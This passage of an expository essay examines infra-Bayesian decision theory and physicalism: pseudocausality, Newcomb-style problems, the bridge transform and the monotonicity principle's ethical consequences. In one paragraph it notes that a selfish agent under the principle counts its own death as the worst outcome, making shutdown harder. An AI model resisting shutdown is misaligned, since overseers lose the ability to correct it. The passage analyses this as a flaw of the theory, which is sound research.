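The guarantee is so low because Murphy can have Omega wrongly predict that she would take both boxes if she saw the second one full. Omega then leaves the second box empty, so she never faces the choice that would prove the prediction wrong. Under the model, taking both boxes is best if the second is empty, but taking one box or both ranks equally if it is full, so whether she gets the million depends on how she breaks the tie.

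The reverse version causes no trouble. Suppose Omega leaves the second box empty only when it predicts that she would take both boxes if she saw it empty. She can plan to take only the second box if it is empty and both boxes if it is full. An empty box would then prove Omega's prediction wrong, so she finds the box full and takes $1,001,000.

Kosoy and Appel call the condition that separates these cases pseudocausality. In Gelb's definition, a problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy π* such that, for every policy π,

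$$\mathrm{supp}(\nu^{\pi}) \subseteq C_{\pi^*} \;\Rightarrow\; \pi \text{ is also optimal.}$$

Here $\mathrm{supp}(\nu^{\pi})$ contains the histories that can occur when the agent follows π and Omega predicts this correctly, and $C_{\pi^*}$ contains the histories in which she always acts as π* would. A problem therefore fails the condition if an agent can do worse than π* while acting as π* would in every situation she meets. In the troublesome version, an agent who always takes both boxes does exactly that. She always sees an empty box and takes both, as the policy in the third row would. The two policies differ only in what they would do with a full box, which she never sees, yet hers earns $1,000 and the other earns $1,000,000.

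Newcomb's problem, XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging are all pseudocausal. Gelb states a theorem that if an agent faces a pseudocausal problem repeatedly and gives enough weight to the distant future, the best loss in the model approaches the best loss in the original problem. Policies that are optimal for the model in this limit are also optimal for the problem.

Even a small chance of seeing the full box can fix the troublesome version. Suppose Omega also fills the box 1% of the time when it predicts two-boxing. If loss is measured from 0 (a gain of $1,001,000) to 1 (no gain), a policy of two-boxing on a full box has a greatest average loss of 0.99, however many rounds there are. One-boxing on a full box and two-boxing on an empty one has the same greatest average loss in a single round, but that loss falls to about 0.37 over 100 rounds and 0.04 over 1,000. Each time Murphy relies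 on a wrong prediction, a full box has another 1% chance of exposing it, which removes that whole history from the calculation.

If Nirvana's reward were infinite, any chance of exposing a wrong prediction would be enough to rule it out, even in one round. Kosoy and Appel also consider a finite version, which pays the highest ordinary reward forever. According to their technical post, *Belief functions and decision theory*, the finite version is mathematically cleaner and fits learning theory better, but it may fail to rule out wrong predictions that the agent is very unlikely to expose or can expose only in the distant future.

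Appel illustrated the problem with Parfit's hitchhiker, stranded in a desert. A driver will take him to the city only if she predicts that he will pay her on arrival. Suppose her predictions are 99% accurate, and that dying is worth 0, surviving and paying 0.4, and surviving without paying 0.5. If Nirvana is worth 100, a policy of paying is worth 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 and refusing is worth 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. If Nirvana is worth only 1, the worst case for a hitchhiker who would pay is that the driver wrongly predicts refusal. He then has a 1% chance of reaching the city and proving her wrong, so paying is worth just 0.01. That is still more than the 0.005 for refusing, so he pays, but Appel thought the numbers suspiciously close and noted that small changes to the problem could produce the wrong choice.

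Kosoy suggested to Filan that pseudocausality might be a reasonable standard of fairness. For any kind of agent, someone can construct a decision problem that punishes agents of that kind, so a theory needs a limit on the problems it has to solve. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed an earlier theory for such problems, requires that the outcome depend on what the agent does and not on the algorithm that led her to do it. Pseudocausality adds that the environment may not punish her for what she would do in a situation that has probability zero. Kosoy wasn't sure this was the right limit. The hitchhiker problem suggests that it is too narrow, since people refuse to help those they expect to cheat them, and someone left in the desert cannot prove that he would have paid.

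Kosoy described two repairs and considered both somewhat hacky. The first assigns an infinitesimal probability to situations that never occur, which makes the mathematics much more complicated. The second makes the agent occasionally take an action it didn't intend. If Omega fills the box according to this noisy action, an agent that Omega expects to two-box will sometimes find the box full. Learning algorithms often need some random exploration anyway, but Kosoy saw no deep philosophical reason for adding it here.

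### Statistics and logical dependence

A participant in the online discussion after the interview objected that infra-Bayesianism deals with the statistics of environments and not with how they work inside. It evaluates actions by how good they look across a set of distributions, whereas the participant wanted a theory of what logically causes the agent's program to succeed. With transparent boxes, the agent's disposition to one-box explains why the box is full, but the model doesn't capture this because it accounts only for contradictions that have some chance of occurring.

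Kosoy replied that the hypotheses do reflect the structure of these problems, so the time it takes to learn one will probably depend on how complex the problem really is. An agent that treated its environment as a black box would need far more trial and error. For example, if Omega's payment depends on what the agent would do in each of ten situations, with two possible actions in each, a black-box agent would have 1,024 policies to try. An agent with a hypothesis that describes how Omega uses its predictions could work out the best policy without trying them all.

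This is a good answer to the charge that the theory only records which policies have succeeded. It doesn't solve the problem with transparent boxes, and Kosoy accepted that the objection had some truth. She said that an agent's beliefs have to take a form it can learn, rather than being a "god-given system of logical relationships". An agent cannot learn by observation what depends on its behaviour in a situation that never arises. A designer could write that dependence into the agent, but the agent would then be relying on the designer's knowledge.

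### A view of choice or a way to reach the same verdicts

The mathematics suggests that a choice restricts which histories are possible, in the past as well as the future. Appel describes pseudocausal influence as reality adjusting itself so that contradictions don't happen, which an agent can exploit by making bad outcomes inconsistent with what it does. A one-boxer rules out every history in which Omega predicted two-boxing, so she gets the million even in the worst history that remains. Her choice does not cause the money to be in the box.

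The view also requires the agent not to treat her action as settled while she is deciding. Appel noticed that in two earlier decision theories, an agent that becomes sufficiently certain it won't take some action then takes it. The Nirvana trick has a similar effect, because contradicting a fixed prediction always looks better to the agent than fulfilling it.

The results don't show that this view is correct. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, the series that includes Gelb's formalization, says the examples show that the theory is optimal where evidential and causal decision theory fail. But "optimal" here means having the lowest expected loss when Omega correctly predicts the policy, which is already the updateless standard. A causal decision theorist can accept every calculation and still reject that standard, on the grounds that the two-boxer took all the money available and Omega had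 arranged in advance to reward one-boxers.

Repeating the problem doesn't settle this disagreement. Gelb points out that her model of Newcomb's problem is equivalent to an ordinary environment in which one-boxing leads to a full box and two-boxing to an empty one. An ordinary reinforcement learner could also learn over many rounds that one-boxing pays more, without having any view about choice or prediction. Counterfactual mugging is a better test, because the payment on tails depends on what the agent would have done on heads.

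The theory makes updateless decision theory precise and adds a way to learn. Kosoy told Filan that nobody had given updateless decision theory a full mathematical definition before infra-Bayesianism. Gelb compares infra-Bayesian decision theory with functional decision theory, a closely related proposal that gives the optimal answer in all her examples, including the one with transparent boxes. She says the infra-Bayesian theory approximates functional decision theory and has the advantage that an agent learning from its environment could run it as code.

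The view that a choice matters only through the histories it rules out could lead to a distinct verdict in the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem. On that view, the agent's plan for a full box makes no difference to her guarantee, so it is reasonable for her to be indifferent about it. Someone who held the view for its own sake could defend that conclusion. Kosoy left open accepting it as a limit on which problems are fair, but she and Appel also looked for ways to make the agent one-box.

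## Infra-Bayesian physicalism and a formal requirement with ethical content

Each hypothesis in the earlier cases describes the world from the agent's side, as a rule for what it will observe after each sequence of actions. Physics describes the world in terms of particles and fields, and gives no observer a special place. To predict the pixels in its camera from the laws of physics, an agent needs "bridge rules", which specify where in the universe it is and how the state of the universe determines what it sees. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel (2021) proposed a way to do without bridge rules.

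Their main complaint is that bridge rules interfere with Occam's razor. Learning agents usually give more weight to simpler hypotheses. The laws of physics may be short, but the rules that connect them to a camera are probably longer than the laws. Some absurd hypotheses also become simple to state. Suppose someone throws a towel over the camera and every pixel goes black. "When all the pixels are black, a constant of nature changes" adds only a few words to a hypothesis about pixels, so the agent has to give it significant weight. In a hypothesis about particles, the same claim would need a long description of the camera.

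Kosoy gave another reason in Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). The hypothesis that someone is simulating the agent may need much simpler bridge rules than the true hypothesis. If it is 100 bits shorter, its prior weight is 2¹⁰⁰ times as large, and anyone who really ran such a simulation could use it to manipulate the agent. An agent that takes its own existence for granted also cannot favour a theory, such as evolution, for explaining why the agent exists.

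### Which programs the world is running

A physicalist hypothesis covers both the state of the physical world and the outputs of computer programs. The agent cannot run every program, so it is uncertain about their outputs as well as about physics. Its hypothesis is a set of joint distributions over the two, or more exactly a set of contributions, which are like distributions except that their totals may be less than 1. The hypothesis can link the two, for instance by making the number on a computer's screen depend on the output of the program it is running.

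The bridge transform determines which programs the world is running under such a hypothesis. Roughly, the world is running a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different.

Suppose there is one program, P, which outputs 0 or 1, and a screen that shows red or green. The agent assigns no probability to P's output. According to its hypothesis, the screen shows red with probability 0.9 if the output is 0 and 0.3 if it is 1. To test whether P might not be running, the transform changes P's output and leaves the screen alone. If the screen really doesn't depend on P, the hypothesis must still allow the result. So the cases where the screen is red and P is not running can have a total probability of at most 0.3, because red is no more likely than that when the output is 1. The cases where the screen is green and P is not running can have at most 0.1.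 Writing $\varphi_0$ and $\varphi_1$ for the distributions of colours under the two outputs, we get

$$P(\text{not running}) \;\le\; \sum_x \min\big(\varphi_0(x), \varphi_1(x)\big) = 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4.$$

The probability that P is running is therefore at least 0.6 and can be as high as 1. When P is running, changing its output without changing the physical facts gives a contradiction, which the transform discards, so these cases always pass the test. Even if the screen shows red with probability 0.9 whatever P outputs, the probability that P is running can be anything from 0 to 1.

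In general, the transform adds to each case a set α of every list of program outputs that the physical facts leave open. With two programs, the possible lists are 00, 01, 10 and 11. If α contains all four, neither program is running. If α is {00, 01}, the first program is running and outputs 0, and the second is not running. If α is {00, 11}, the physical facts determine that the programs agree but not what either outputs, so there isn't always a yes-or-no answer to whether a program is running.

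The agent locates itself by looking for its own source code. A hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room if the physical world depends on what the agent's program does when its input is a red room. The agent needs no bridge rule, because the same test works for every program.

The agent's values also concern programs. Kosoy and Appel could not define these values over physical states, because one hypothesis may describe the world as particles and another as strings. Finding people or paperclips in each description would require another bridge rule. A selfish agent wants the world to run its own program with pleasant inputs. An agent that cares about other people wants the world to run the computations that make up their lives.

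### The monotonicity principle

Let L(y, α) be the agent's loss when y is the true list of outputs and α is the set of lists that the physical facts leave open. The monotonicity principle requires this loss function to be monotonically non-decreasing in α:

$$L(y,\alpha) \le L(y,\alpha') \quad \text{whenever } y \in \alpha \subseteq \alpha'.$$

A larger α means the world determines fewer facts about programs. In Kosoy's rough summary, "the more computations the universe runs, the better", though the principle also allows the agent not to care.

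The requirement exists because the agent minimizes its greatest expected loss. Suppose the agent can connect the screen to P so that the colour reveals P's output, use the noisy connection above, or leave the screen unconnected.

| Connection | Probability that P runs | Greatest expected loss if running costs 1 | Greatest expected loss if not running costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 1 | 0 |
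| Noisy | 0.6 to 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| None | 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |

An agent that wants P to run has a reason to connect the screen. An agent that wants P not to run has no reason to disconnect it, because in the worst case P runs anyway. Kosoy and Appel prove the general result. For any loss function L, define

$$L_{\max}(y,\alpha') = \max_{y\in\alpha\subseteq\alpha'} L(y,\alpha).$$

This new function obeys the principle and gives every policy the same greatest expected loss as L, so we can assume the principle without changing what any agent does. If a loss function penalizes running P, the agent will act as if the penalty applied whether or not P ran.

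The proof depends on the transform never ruling out that a program is running. Kosoy and Appel defend this by considering finer descriptions of the world. A description in terms of tennis balls may give no sign of a program P, while a description of the same world in terms of atoms shows a tiny computer running it. They want a finer description only to narrow the agent's uncertainty, but if the coarse description had ruled out that P was running, the finer one would have to bring that possibility back. Kosoy told Filan that even below quantum fields there might be things "we don't know about that encode lots of suffering humans".

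### What this means for suffering

Suppose program S is a person's life in agony and program H is a happy life. For any fixed outputs, the principle requires that running either program alone is no worse than running neither, and that running both is no worse than running either alone. For example, the losses could be 1 for neither, 0.9 for S alone, 0.1 for H alone and 0.1 for both.

An agent with these losses still prefers H to S. If it can run only one of them, it runs H, and it may cure a sick person so that she has a pleasant life instead of a painful one. But it prefers a world containing only S to an empty one, and it doesn't mind if someone adds S to a world that already contains H. It therefore cannot act on the judgment, which most people share, that a life of agony is bad in itself and so creating one needs a justification even when happy people exist elsewhere.

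Kosoy and Appel draw similar conclusions about selfish agents. Such an agent must count its own death as the worst outcome, which makes it harder to get the agent to shut down. Creating another copy of itself can never make things worse from its perspective. In the loss function they propose, only the best-off copy counts, so if one copy has a loss of 0.2 and another 0.9, the agent's loss is 0.2.

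They nevertheless argue that an AI system that learned its user's values and applied them in this form would usually do nearly what the user wanted. It would fail if it had to choose between destroying everything and something worse, but by then things would already have gone badly wrong. It might also create several disconnected worlds, some of them terrible, though it would rarely have an incentive to. They mention one exception, a system that tries to satisfy several users by giving each a separate world, where one user's world contains things that another considers atrocities. The argument is plausible for a system with one user and good options, but it is least reassuring about the cases where it matters most that suffering is bad.

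### Attempts to keep or drop the principle

Kosoy and Appel found the principle odd and were unsure what to make of it. They thought it most plausible that a perfect physicalist must obey it but that people are not perfect physicalists, since evolution gave us no reason to be. This may explain people's preferences, but it doesn't show that they are mistaken. Someone can believe that she is wholly physical, and that her mind is a computation, and still think it would be better if a computation in agony stopped.

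They also suggested that a preference for death over a bad life might be a belief about what follows death. An agent has never died before, so it can't be certain what follows, and a small probability of an afterlife would make death better than the worst possible outcome. They said similar reasoning applies to agents that care about others. But a person can want someone's pain to end without expecting anything to come after death.

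The remaining possibilities were that the formalism was wrong or that we should accept its consequences. In a review about a year later, Kosoy called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory and wrote that every solution she knew "requires biting a strange philosophical bullet".

In April 2025, Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* presented a version without the requirement, using mathematics that he credits to Kosoy. (He uses "monotonicity principle" to mean that the original transform never rules out that a program is running, whereas the 2021 paper uses it for the resulting requirement on losses.) He calls the original transform liberal and defines a conservative one. Roughly, the conservative transform keeps only the possibilities in which the world settles as few facts about programs as the hypothesis allows. If the screen shows red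 with probability 0.9 whatever P outputs, then under the conservative transform P is not running. For an agent that wants P not to run, leaving the screen unconnected therefore gives a loss of 0 and connecting it fully gives a loss of 1, so the agent leaves it unconnected.

This also makes sense of an agent that avoids "mindcrime", which is harming a person by simulating her in detail. Ogren's agent can use rough methods to predict that an experience would be unpleasant without running the whole computation. Under the old principle, it could not have objected to running it. He warns that avoiding mindcrime too strictly might stop the agent from learning, and suggests it may need to tolerate a small risk of it.

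The revision has a drawback, which Ogren illustrates with an agent that has no idea what P outputs or how P relates to physics. The conservative transform implies that P is definitely not running. If the agent adopts the narrower hypothesis that P outputs 1, the transform implies that P is running. The more informative hypothesis therefore introduces a possibility that the less informative one excluded. It also seems wrong for complete ignorance to produce confidence that computation and physics are unconnected.

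In 2021, Kosoy and Appel considered a similar way to avoid the principle but rejected it because they expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn. Whether it does is still unclear. The revised theory lets an agent treat suffering as bad, but nobody has shown that such an agent can learn well. Neither version has a proven regret bound, and Ogren describes the missing connection with learning theory as the biggest hole in the theory.

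### A reading of quantum mechanics

Kosoy and Appel's 2021 examples have an ordinary set of physical states, as in classical physics. Quantum mechanics instead uses a formula called the Born rule to give a probability distribution for the result of each possible measurement. It does not in general give a joint distribution for measurements that cannot be made together, such as those of a particle's exact position and momentum. Physicists and philosophers disagree about what this implies about the world.

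Kosoy gave Filan a preliminary answer, in which the universe measures every quantity and each gets one definite value. The Born rule gives the probabilities for each quantity separately, while the agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about how the quantities are correlated. She believed she could prove that the bridge transform then gives the usual predictions, but had worked out the details only in some simple cases. There is no multiverse on this view, although an experiment that put a person in the position of Schrödinger's cat could produce several copies of that person. The view gives up locality, roughly the idea that distant events cannot influence each other faster than light. Kosoy said that, as far as she could tell, the view is still consistent with special relativity.

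The monotonicity principle also affects how an agent plans for correlations. Suppose each of two quantities reveals a program's output half the time. The program runs with probability 1/2 if they always reveal it together, and with probability 1 if they never do. If an agent obeys the principle and wants the program to run, it plans for the correlation that gives 1/2. Kosoy says it is "as if the universe is really lazy" and runs as few computations as it can.

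But under the hypothesis, the correlation is merely unknown. The lazy universe comes from taking the worst case for an agent with a particular kind of values. If an agent could want the program not to run, its worst case would be a universe in which the program always runs. The calculation therefore describes a world to plan for, and we would need another argument to conclude that the actual world is like that.

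A later post, *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, develops what it calls a computationalist interpretation, with examples and theorems. Ogren notes that several of the proofs use monotonicity, so someone who drops the principle to let suffering count as bad would have to revisit those proofs.

### Where the commitments come from

Sets of distributions are essential for determining which programs the world is running. Suppose the agent gave each output of P a probability of exactly 1/2. Changing the output in the cases where P is not running would alter those probabilities, which the hypothesis doesn't allow. P would then count as running no matter what the screen did. Kosoy says that with a single distribution, more or less every program is always running.

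For the same reason, whether a program P counts as running depends partly on what the agent assumes. If the agent's hypothesis specifies P's output, P counts as running even if no computer has run it. Kosoy and Appel ask whether this makes running subjective. They tentatively answer that an agent that has learned P's output is part of the physical world, so the physical world now contains that information. This answer is reasonable when the agent has worked out the output, but less so when the agent is only considering a hypothesis that specifies it.

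Using sets of probabilities does not by itself imply the monotonicity principle, since Ogren's version uses them without implying it. The principle also depends on the decision rule. An agent that used the liberal transform but planned for the best case would have the opposite problem. It could avoid running bad programs but would see no point in running good ones, because in the best case they would already be running.

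Other ethical consequences come from computationalism, the view that what exists and what matters depend only on which computations run. Kosoy accepts that a simulation of something is worth as much as the thing itself, and holds that the number of copies with the same history is meaningless. There is no clear point at which one copy becomes two, because a single computer may calculate every byte twice to guard against errors, much as two servers may run the same program. Ten identical lives of agony would then count the same as one. The 2025 version keeps this view, since it still depends only on whether a computation runs anywhere. Computationalism doesn't require the monotonicity principle either, because one can believe that only computations matter and that some of them are bad.

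The principle comes from combining worst-case planning with a transform that never rules out that a program is running. That feature of the transform has a reasonable motivation, which is that more detailed knowledge should narrow an agent's uncertainty. But Kosoy and Appel say that most of the justification for their definition comes from its "pleasing mathematical properties", and none of those properties is evidence about whether agony is bad. Kosoy counted the definition's conflict with the judgment that agony is bad as an objection to the theory, and the revised definition gives up one of those properties to remove the conflict.
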